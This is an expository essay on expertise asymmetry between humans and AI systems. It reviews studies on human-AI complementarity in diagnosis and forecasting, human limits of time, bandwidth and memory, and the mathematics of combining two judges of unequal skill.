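# Expertise Asymmetry Between Humans and AI, and What It Does to Joint Decisions

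## Expertise asymmetry and joint decisions: the basic ideas

Expertise asymmetry is a lasting difference in how well two partners can do a task, such as the difference between a surgeon and a patient or a tax lawyer and a client. Between people and AI systems, it arises mainly because a machine can calculate faster, keep more in memory and learn from more examples than any person. Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists study it, largely because people and AI systems now make many decisions together, and the less expert partner often has the final say.

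*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a study in which mock juries considered a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a CT scan of a patient's head, while an AI system flagged a bleed on the same scan. The radiologist was wrong, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The figure was 78.7% in a second scenario, in which the doctor missed a lung cancer that the AI flagged. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they had data on the system's error rate, which seems the right response. The doctor had to judge how much weight to give a flag from a system that also raises false alarms. Hindsight makes the doctor look merely stubborn because the system happened to be right in both scenarios.

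Reading the scan is an information-processing task, meaning that it starts from evidence, ends in a judgement, and has a right answer that someone can establish, if only later. Expertise is how well a partner does such a task, measured over many cases, so a single disagreement doesn't show which partner has more. Expertise is also specific to a task. A system that beats the radiologist at spotting bleeds may be useless for judging whether a frail patient would survive the operation. The asymmetry counts as lasting when study can't remove it. A doctor can catch up on a missed guideline in an hour, but not on the ten million scans a system may have been trained on.

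The diagnosis is a joint decision, meaning that both a human and an AI system contribute to it, whoever has the final say. If the hospital accepted the system's reading without involving a doctor, that would be automation.

### Different evidence, or different use of the same evidence

The radiologist and the system might disagree for two reasons, which Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. Under information asymmetry, one partner has evidence that the other lacks, known as private information. The system has the pixels of the scan, while the radiologist may also have talked to the patient and read the medical records. The machine can have private information too. For example, a driver-assistance system may use laser measurements of the road that the driver never sees. Under capability asymmetry,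 both partners look at the same evidence, but one makes better use of it. The system may detect a variation in brightness too slight for the eye, or the radiologist may understand what caused an odd shadow.

The difference matters in practice because one partner can give the other evidence much more easily than a capability. The doctor can close part of the information gap by typing the patient's history into the system.

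Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on each. In the first, 101 online participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI model's estimates, and then gave a final figure. Everyone had basic facts such as size and number of bedrooms, but only some participants also saw a photograph, and the model never did. Working alone, people with the photograph were off by $200,510 on average, compared with $163,080 for the model. When they adjusted the model's estimates, the average error fell to $148,009, significantly lower than the model's. Without the photograph, the joint error was $160,095, which was not significantly different from the model's. People who were less accurate than the model overall still improved its estimates because they had seen information it lacked.

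In the second experiment, 144 participants classified distorted pictures with help from one of two AI models. Both models were wrong on about 27% of the pictures, and people alone on about 30%. The researchers had trained one of the models to do well on the pictures that people find hard. The joint error was 24.7% with the ordinary model and 14.6% with the specially trained one. Although the models were equally accurate, one helped people much more than the other because its mistakes fell on different pictures. This result may not carry over to medicine. Anyone can look again at a blurred picture of a dog and see that the label "car" is wrong, but a radiologist who cannot see a faint bleed will not see it on a second look either.

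Some disagreements between people and AI have little to do with expertise, because the two are doing different tasks. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) lists differences between people and machine-learning (ML) models in evidence and processing, but puts differences in the task itself ahead of both. Its example is a hospital tool that used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. This contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. More data or faster computation would have made the tool better at predicting costs, but a doctor who disagreed with it was judging how much care the patient needed.

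### Three yardsticks

Whether a pair does well depends on what one compares it with. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system will compare the doctor who uses it with the doctor alone. If the assisted doctor does better, that is augmentation. A hospital wondering whether it still needs the doctor for this task will compare the pair with the AI alone. The most demanding comparison is with whichever of the two is better by itself, and a pair that passes it achieves complementarity. In symbols, with *L* for the average error,

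*L*(pair) < min { *L*(human), *L*(AI) }.

A pair can make fewer errors than its better member, as an invented example from Hemmer and colleagues shows. Out of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, but they are both wrong on only 5. If somebody could always pick the partner who was right, the pair would make 5 errors. In the example, the pair adopts the human's correct answer in 3 of the 8 cases that only the human had solved, and discussion leads it to the right answer in 3 cases that both had got wrong. It also gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. This leaves 13 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 9 errors, fewer than either partner makes alone but well above the 5 that always picking the right partner would leave.

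Real human-AI pairs often pass the first comparison but fail the last. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. One group worked without AI. The other group answered first, then saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies that followed a similar sequence. Two of those seven studies appear below with the kidney trial.

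| Task | Source | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Beats the human? | Beats the better of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases | Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | Yes | No |
| Knee MRI | Campagner and colleagues | 76% | 80% | 77% | Yes | No |
| Spinal X-ray | Campagner and colleagues | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes | Yes |

The kidney trial is the starkest example. Access to GPT-5 raised the doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points, a large gain for a medical aid, but still left them almost 20 points below GPT-5 alone. Most of this gap came from doctors rejecting good advice. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers where they were wrong at first and the suggestion was right. Bad advice did very little harm, spoiling only one of 69 answers that were right at first. However, the trial used written cases, with the relevant facts already gathered and no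 patient in the room. Doctors could not benefit from private information, so the trial measures capability asymmetry almost alone and probably overstates GPT-5's advantage.

A better way of working together can narrow the gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4 assess each case separately. The system then set out where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. Those with the system scored 85% if they saw its analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first. An earlier trial gave doctors the unmodified model on the same cases and found no significant gain. The pairs still did not outperform the AI alone, which averaged 87%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

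Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies. In three of them the human-AI pair achieved complementarity, and in all three the humans were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four the AI was more accurate, and the pair's accuracy fell between that of the humans and the AI. Seven studies are too few to establish a rule, and the large gain on spinal X-rays comes from only seven orthopaedists. But the pattern is what we would expect if a wide gap in expertise makes complementarity harder to reach.

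### Is complementarity the right thing to want?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think that researchers rely too much on this one measure. If an AI never makes a mistake, a doctor who accepts its answers will diagnose every patient correctly, but the pair will still fail the test because it can't beat a perfect score. An unskilled human and a poor AI can pass by doing better together than either does alone, even if they still do badly. The measure also covers only accuracy. An overall gain can hide a higher error rate for one group of patients, and a tiny improvement that took hours of extra checking passes just as a large one that took little effort does. No one can use the measure during a decision, because computing it requires the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues add that pairs seldom pass the test,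 citing a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which pairs often beat the human alone but on average did not beat the better partner alone.

They propose treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside things like training, monitoring and clear responsibility for errors. Such a record is neither necessary nor sufficient to show reliability.

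Most of these objections are fair, though some are weaker than they seem. Every accuracy figure is retrospective, including the doctor's own. The perfect AI is a problem only because the test uses a strict inequality, and allowing ties would remove it. The objections about cost and fairness are more serious. A hospital could reasonably keep a doctor working with an AI even if the pair scores a little below the AI alone, for instance because patients want someone to be accountable for the decision. But the hospital would be accepting some extra wrong diagnoses, and it needs to compare the pair with the better partner to know how many.

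### Why comparative advantage does not settle the matter

According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, someone who is worse at every task can still be worth working with, provided the disadvantage is greater at some tasks than at others. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can read 100 scans or draft 50 letters to patients, while a doctor can read 4 scans or write 4 letters. The system is far faster at both, but it could read two scans in the time it takes to write a letter, while the doctor could read only one. If the clinic needs four letters, the doctor can write them while the system reads 100 scans. If the system writes them instead and the doctor reads scans, only 96 scans get read in total. The doctor is useful as long as the system's time is scarce, so that each letter it writes means two fewer scans read.

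This is a sound argument for dividing up work, in a clinic or in a firm. It does not apply to the CT scan at the start, because there the two partners are judging the same thing. Rastogi and colleagues distinguish routing, which sends each case to one partner, from collaboration, in which the two communicate about a single case. Comparative advantage is an argument for routing. When two partners produce one judgement between them, the weaker one's contribution can only change the stronger one's output, for better or worse, rather than add to it.

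Some arithmetic makes the danger plain. Let the system be right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no scans and the doctor on 70, with independent mistakes. On average they are both right on 63 scans and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the remaining 34, and there the system is right 27 times and the doctor 7. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they end up right on 63 + 17 = 80 scans, ten fewer than the system would have managed alone. If the doctor always wins, the total is 70. With no clue as to which disagreements are which, the best policy is to follow the system in all 34, and then the doctor might as well not have looked. (Where the answer is a quantity, such as a price, the partners can also average, and a small weight on the weaker estimate may help.)

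The doctor improves on the system only by recognising enough of those 7 scans without overruling it on too many of the 27. Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairs in which the AI is the more accurate partner and any answer both members agree on becomes the pair's answer. Such a pair is more accurate than either member alone if and only if the human is right in more than half of the cases where the human's answer prevails over the AI's.

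The knee MRI study fell just short of that. Radiologists and AI disagreed 507 times. The radiologists kept their own reading in 440 of those cases and were right in 202, or 46%. At least one of the two was right in about 95% of all readings, so the potential was considerable. Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts fit that explanation poorly. In all four studies where the AI was ahead and the pair failed, clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements. They seem to have overruled the AI too often, and in the wrong cases.

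The AI can also be the weaker judge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which advice from a weak AI makes a person's decisions worse when the AI's evidence largely repeats what the person already has, because the harm from misusing the advice exceeds the little it adds. If the AI is very strong, the person still misuses its advice, and the AI does better deciding alone. Complementarity is possible only between those two levels of ability, and that range narrows as the evidence overlaps more.

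## How computation and storage give AI its advantage

What a person can add to an AI system's judgement depends a good deal on how far ahead the system is. Most of its lead comes from limits that all humans share but that a machine's owner can overcome by spending money. Griffiths (2020) names three of these limits in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*: people have little time, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

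### Time, brainpower and copying

A life of a hundred years lasts about 877,000 hours, sleep included, and everything a person learns from experience has to fit into it. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years will see 440,000 scans. Seeing ten million would take 23 careers. A developer who wants a system to learn from ten million scans can run the training for longer or spread it over more machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best Go players in history, had several human lifetimes of simulated play behind it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that someone talking non-stop at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. (He counts every token as a whole word. At the usual rate of about three quarters of a word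 per token, the figure is nearer 3,800 years.)

When a problem is too big for a computer to solve in the time available, an engineer can add processors. People can't add to their brains, so they break the problem into parts, set subgoals and reuse old solutions. Griffiths argues that these habits look like the essence of intelligence only because we are short of computation. A program with enough of it can plan directly to the final goal and needs no subgoals. In his example, the Rubik's cube, computers have established that no scrambled cube needs more than 20 turns, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern that anyone could learn. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 turns, because these require only a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences and fit into a short booklet.

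The limit on communication may matter most. A surgeon who has done 5,000 operations can teach, write and demonstrate, but her trainee will still need years of training. Griffiths describes language, teaching and scientific journals as ways to pass on some experience despite this limit. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer can copy exactly onto a thousand machines. The copies can then gather different experience at the same time and pool it.

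Each of these limits makes the others worse. A person who is short of time cannot add a second brain, and getting help from someone else requires talking, which is slow.

Measuring a machine's experience in human lifetimes overstates its advantage. A child is born with a brain shaped by evolution, which Griffiths compares to a long earlier round of training, and can learn what a tiger is from very few tigers. Much of the machine's extra experience makes up for a poorer start, so it learns less from five thousand years of speech than a human would. The machine also loses much of its advantage in fields where data are scarce, such as particle physics.

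### How fast people take things in

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper's simplest example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

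Competition records can be used to estimate how quickly people take in information. A pack of 52 cards can lie in about 2²²⁶ different orders, so memorising a shuffled pack means taking in 226 bits. The record holder did this in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Someone who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. Hand movement doesn't seem to be the limit, because a champion at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded took in the 65 bits of a scrambled cube at about 12 bits per second by inspection alone.

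The senses supply far more than this. A single cone, one of the colour-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Roughly one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does. *The restless brain* gives higher figures, with ten billion bits per second reaching the retina and at most 100 in awareness, but the ratio is the same.

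The arithmetic is simple, but people dispute what it leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip would make the rate vastly higher, though he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about skilled movement, noting that turning one face of a cube counts as a single choice, however much finger control it takes. Jiang also leaves open whether a faster stream of thought runs behind the behaviour. Even for conscious tasks, "about 10" is a loose summary. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and the rate for speech is 39 in a study of 17 languages but only 13 when calculated from words per minute.

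The ratio of a hundred million is also less specific to humans than it sounds, because any classifier is meant to discard most of its input. A colour photograph of one megapixel takes 24 million bits to store, and a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories reduces it to about 10 bits. A system that flags bleeds reduces a whole CT scan to one bit.

Zheng and Meister's low rate applies to learning as well as acting, since the memory champions were taking information in. They also argue that people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give a player an enormous advantage. A program can examine many at once if it has the processors, and reading can be divided among processors too. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the machines together process about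 1.7 million tokens a second, while a person reading 250 words a minute reads five or six.

### How much people and models can store

Zheng and Meister estimate human memory both by how much the brain could store and by how much a person could take in over a lifetime, and the two results differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each can take on enough different strengths to hold about 5 bits, which gives a capacity of about 50 terabytes. But a person who took in 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

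Both numbers are upper bounds, and the larger one may measure the wrong thing. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) lists evidence against the standard view that lasting memories are stored in synapses. For instance, every two weeks the brain replaces most of the tiny spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, yet memories can last a lifetime. The smaller number depends on the disputed figure of 10 bits per second. If unconscious learning takes in information faster than that, the total could be much higher, although Zheng and Meister know of no convincing case.

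Researchers can measure a language model's storage more directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. The researchers gave each model more and more strings until the amount it stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

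Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds up to about 2 bits per parameter in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. This second figure is a lower bound, because training was short and the count excluded strings that the adapter had only partly learned.

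The largest model tested in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters. It could hold 160 gigabytes at 0.8 bits per parameter, or 720 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. That is between 40 and 180 times what Zheng and Meister think a person could take in over a century, but far less than the 50 terabytes they estimate the brain's synapses could hold. On these figures, AI's storage advantage comes mostly from taking in more information, since people may have room for far more than they have time to learn.

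Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute for 70 years gets through about 770 million words, or roughly a billion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 15,000 such lifetimes of reading. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it cannot have memorised most of the text. Morris and colleagues found that models store individual examples until their capacity is full, then begin to learn general patterns instead.

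Whether a task calls for patterns or for particular facts therefore makes a difference to what a bigger or better machine can do. Li tested models with 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known institution was founded. Nobody can work out a date like that from general principles, so a model either has it in store or doesn't. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although by an estimate that Li cites, models need only half as many parameters for the same general capability every three and a half months. Better methods can squeeze skill into less space, but they have not done so for facts. Even the largest model could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. (A system can also search files that hold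 such facts, as a doctor can, but the doctor then has to read what turns up at five or six tokens a second.)

### One chess ending, four programs

Memory and calculation can substitute for each other. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino illustrate this with the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The player with the queen can force a win from nearly every position, but this is hard against good defence. They describe four ways of programming a computer to play this ending.

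| Method | What the program stores | What it works out at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the position | About four million positions, each with its best move | Almost nothing |
| Match the position to a move | A much smaller set of rules | Which rule fits |
| Match the position to a subgoal | Rules and a list of subgoals | Which subgoal fits, and how to reach it |
| Search the whole game tree | The rules of chess | Every line of play to the end |

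Suppose that each player in a chess game always has ten legal moves, and that the win takes ten moves by each side. A program that searches the whole tree must check 10²⁰ lines of play, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion lines a second. Suppose also that a chess expert can split the win into five stages, each taking two moves by each side and ending in a position from which the rest is easier. Each stage has 10⁴ lines, so the program has to search only 50,000 in all. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so five short trees contain far fewer lines than one long one. The program needs some extra memory for the stages and for the rules it uses to identify which stage it is in.

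A program can make the same trade without any expert. Its 10²⁰ lines pass repeatedly through the same few million positions. Using a technique due to the AI researcher Donald Michie, it can store the result the first time it works out a position, so it never has to work out that position again. Once it has stored them all, it has built the table. Compressing the table makes the opposite trade, saving memory but requiring extra calculation to unpack each entry.

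Learning the table would take a person about 23 years at a minute per entry and eight hours a day, even if they forgot nothing. Searching the tree is hopeless, and even the 50,000 lines of the staged version would take 14 hours at one line a second. So human players narrow the search further than the staged program does. They rely on a few aims, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and dismiss most moves without examining them. These aims are good enough to beat another human, but two masters discovered in 1977 that they were not good enough to beat the table's perfect defence. Michie's "human window" lies in the same region between storing everything and searching everything, where a method requires no more memory and calculation than people can manage.

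van Emden and Vellino argue that a machine on a tight budget would end up in the middle too. If memory and processing both cost money, and each extra unit of one saves less and less of the other, the cheapest program uses some of each. Their argument holds only in an imaginary market, as they admit, because the cheapest computer on sale can hold the entire table for this ending. Nothing forces its owner to look for ideas that would make the table shorter.

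Chess has an estimated 10⁵⁰ legal positions, and no machine will ever store them all or search the full game tree. A strong chess program therefore has to combine memory and calculation, as a grandmaster does, but it has vastly more of both. Language models that compress 7 terabytes of text into a few gigabytes face a similar limit. They have to generalise because they can't store all the text, but a generalisation that fits easily into eight billion parameters may be far too large for a person to hold in mind.

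### How large the lead is now

AI's lead varies widely between tasks. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 named the right diagnosis about twice as often as unaided clinicians, and in mathematics AI systems now solve problems that no one had been able to solve. Results are much closer in work where the right answer is harder to determine.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well human experts and AI models choose experiments in AI research. It set eight open-ended research tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. Each expert or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. The score was based on how much computing the experiments used to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each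 task, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight or very large. The result still matters because Opus 5.5 needed fewer experiments than the experts, so running more experiments can't explain its lead. By this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of a recent speed-up, so the gain may lie more in reaching good results with fewer experiments than in reaching results that people can't.

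Humans and AI are even more closely matched in forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time, so this counts as a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a different set of questions. The best individual people still have a small lead, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

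Forecasting bots read much faster than human forecasters but only match them, possibly because much of what decides a forecasting question has not happened yet or has left no public trace, so extra computation has little information to use. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, since the bots may still be improving.

People also still seem better than AI at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They estimate that human researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for random guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The agents got the broad directions right but did much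 worse on concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, similarly find that in political science the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

The results from TASTE and IdeaTaste are weaker evidence than they look, because both use human choices as the correct answers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. The results do show that models and researchers still differ about what is interesting, but it may take years to find out who was right.

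### Evidence the machine never receives

In the chess ending, the position and the rules determine the best move, so a machine that has both can find it by calculation. Few decisions outside games come with all the information needed to determine the best choice.

Information theory puts a limit on what calculation can achieve. Let *X* be the truth that a system is trying to establish, *E* its evidence, and *f*(*E*) the result of any calculation on that evidence. Write *I* for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

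*I*(*X*; *f*(*E*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *E*).

Processing evidence cannot yield more information about the truth than the evidence already contains. More computation can bring a system closer to that limit but cannot raise it. Machines get closer than people, who leave much of the information in a scan unused.

Suppose 1,000 patients have scans and records that are alike in every relevant way, and an operation is safe only for those who have not been taking aspirin. 600 of them have been taking it without telling anyone. The AI can't tell the patients apart, so the best it can do is advise every patient against the operation, which is right 600 times. With a hundred times as much hardware, it would still be right 600 times. A doctor who reads scans badly but asks each patient about aspirin could be right nearly every time.

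Computation can sometimes produce new evidence. AlphaGo's developers could generate as many games as they liked because they had the exact rules of Go, and the models in TasteVal could run experiments. But no simulator can show which medicines a particular patient has at home, so someone has to look or ask, and then tell the system.

People can tell the system what they know only at human speed, perhaps 13 bits per second for ordinary speech. But private information is often short. It takes about a second to say "She takes aspirin," and, as Jiang points out, a few words can convey a lot to a listener who shares the background. Knowing what to pass on is harder. The doctor has noticed many things about the patient, most of them irrelevant or already in the records, and has to guess which one would change the system's answer.

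## Combining two judgements of unequal quality

At a minimum, a doctor and an AI system can exchange their answers, with a confidence level for each. Psychologists have studied how well pairs of people decide when they share only this information, and the results suggest how much a weaker judge can add to a stronger one.

### Two people and a faint patch

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of volunteers two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display was a ring of six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then they learned which display was correct.

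A person's sensitivity, *s*, is how steeply their accuracy rises as the odd patch becomes easier to see. Someone with twice the sensitivity does equally well with half the difference in contrast. In the first experiment, the partners had similar sensitivities, and the pairs outperformed their better members. In the second, the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. The benefit then disappeared, and when the weaker partner had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone.

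Bahrami and colleagues explain both results with a model in which the partners share only their confidence. Let *d* be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch is in the second display and negative if it is in the first. Each person perceives *d* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and sensitivity is 1/σ. Confidence is the perceived difference divided by σ, so it measures how large that difference is compared with the person's usual noise. The pair adds the two confidences and chooses the second display if the sum is positive.

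Each confidence is on average *s* × *d*, with noise of standard deviation 1. The sum is therefore on average (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × *d*. If the partners' errors are independent, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

This is larger than *s*₁, the stronger partner's sensitivity, only if *s*₂/*s*₁ is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

The weaker partner does harm because the two confidences are equally noisy, but the weaker partner's contains less signal. The best rule multiplies each confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding them, which is the same as weighting each perception by its precision, 1/σ². The pair's sensitivity is then √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which never falls below *s*₁. But partners can do this only if they know how reliable the other person is, as well as how sure that person feels. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012),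 in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, describe two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. If one umpire is very sure that it did, the other can't tell whether he saw a large overstep unclearly or a small one clearly.

The table takes a patch that the stronger partner, with a sensitivity of 1, gets right 84.1% of the time.

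| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Weaker partner alone | Pair adding confidences | Pair with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 85.6% (*s* = 1.06) | 86.8% (*s* = 1.12) |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 82.1% (*s* = 0.92) | 85.2% (*s* = 1.04) |

When the weaker partner has 0.3 times the stronger one's sensitivity, adding confidences gives the weaker perception 23% of the weight when it should get 8%. The best weights would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point. The possible benefit shrinks roughly with the square of the sensitivity ratio, so a partner with a tenth of the stronger one's sensitivity could raise the pair's sensitivity by at most half a percent. When the gap is that wide, bad weighting can hurt the pair much more than good weighting can help.

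Two further experiments tested what partners need to benefit from deciding together. Pairs who could see each other's choices but not talk did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs did better than their better member when they could talk, even if they never learned the right answer. Knowing each other's track record was therefore not enough, and the partners needed to know how sure each person was about the case at hand.

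### Equal weight for unequal partners

The second experiment was a little unfair to the volunteers because the noise came and went at random and nobody told them about it, so they couldn't learn who was weaker. When an asymmetry in expertise lasts, partners can learn about it and adjust.

They seem to adjust very little. Mahmoodi and colleagues ran a similar task in Denmark, Iran and China, and found that people gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, whatever the real difference in ability. This "equality bias" persisted even when the researchers told participants about the gap or paid them for joint accuracy. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahrami, who worked on the study, gives the example of people who share a home and give each other's views equal weight when choosing utility suppliers, although one of them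 may be much better with money.

*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews evidence that people who work together start to express confidence in similar ways, which may be part of the explanation. If a novice and an expert say "fairly sure" equally often, the phrase no longer helps anyone tell them apart. The review also describes experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which pairs kept trusting the more confident answer on questions where confidence was misleading, and did worse together than alone.

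Equal weighting is even riskier when the partners average numerical estimates. If their errors are independent, the average is more accurate than the stronger partner's estimate only when the weaker partner's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times the stronger partner's. For a valuer whose estimates are typically off by £10,000, averaging with a colleague who is typically off by £15,000 reduces the typical error to about £9,000, but averaging with one who is typically off by £20,000 raises it to about £11,200.

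These experiments paired people with other people, and someone might defer more readily to a machine. But the clinicians in the kidney trial accepted only about half of GPT-5's corrections. That is roughly what would happen if they gave its judgement and their own equal weight, though stubbornness would also explain it.

### When one partner is a machine

So far the partners' errors have been independent. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when they are not. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories and distorted each one to four different degrees, making 4,800 pictures. A group of 145 people labelled the pictures and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks also labelled them, after different amounts of retraining that left some less accurate than people and some more accurate. The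 networks are old (one of them, AlexNet, dates from 2012), so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the mathematics of combining judgements still applies.

In the researchers' model, each judge has a hidden score for every category. The correct category tends to score higher, by a margin that depends on the judge's ability, but two judges may err in the same direction on the same picture. A network gives a probability for every category, while a person gives only a label and a rough confidence. From pictures with known answers, the model estimates the ability of each kind of judge, how people use the confidence scale, and the correlation ρ between the judges' errors. It then computes the most probable category for each new picture.

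The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. In the notation used above, the sensitivity of the best possible pair follows from

*s*(pair)² = *s*₁² + (*s*₂ − ρ*s*₁)² / (1 − ρ²).

When ρ is zero, this reduces to the optimum from the patch experiment. The last term is the weaker judge's contribution, which is zero when the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the stronger one's equals ρ. With ρ at 0.4, pairing a judge whose sensitivity is 1 with one whose sensitivity is 0.5 gives a joint sensitivity of only 1.006, compared with 1.12 if their errors were independent.

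A partner at 0.3 also raises it to 1.006. Below 0.4, however, the weaker judge's score is more useful as a measure of the error both judges share than as evidence about the picture, so the best rule subtracts it. A computer with good estimates of all the quantities can do this. Two people discussing a scan would be unlikely to think of it, and they would do worse than the stronger judge alone if they gave the weaker opinion any positive weight.

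Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test than complementarity as defined earlier, in which their hybrid pair has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, not just its own two members. The test suits a hospital, where a second AI system is usually cheaper than a doctor's time. The hybrid passed only within what they call a "relatively narrow band". With the correlations they used to predict this band, the formula allows the network's sensitivity to be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. The band widens as human and machine errors become less correlated, and would stretch from about 0.5 to 2.4 if they were completely independent.

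Asking people how sure they were also helped. On the most distorted pictures, hybrid pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their labels and 68.6% when it also used the human's three-level confidence rating. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the model also used the network's confidence and corrected for each judge's habitual mistakes.

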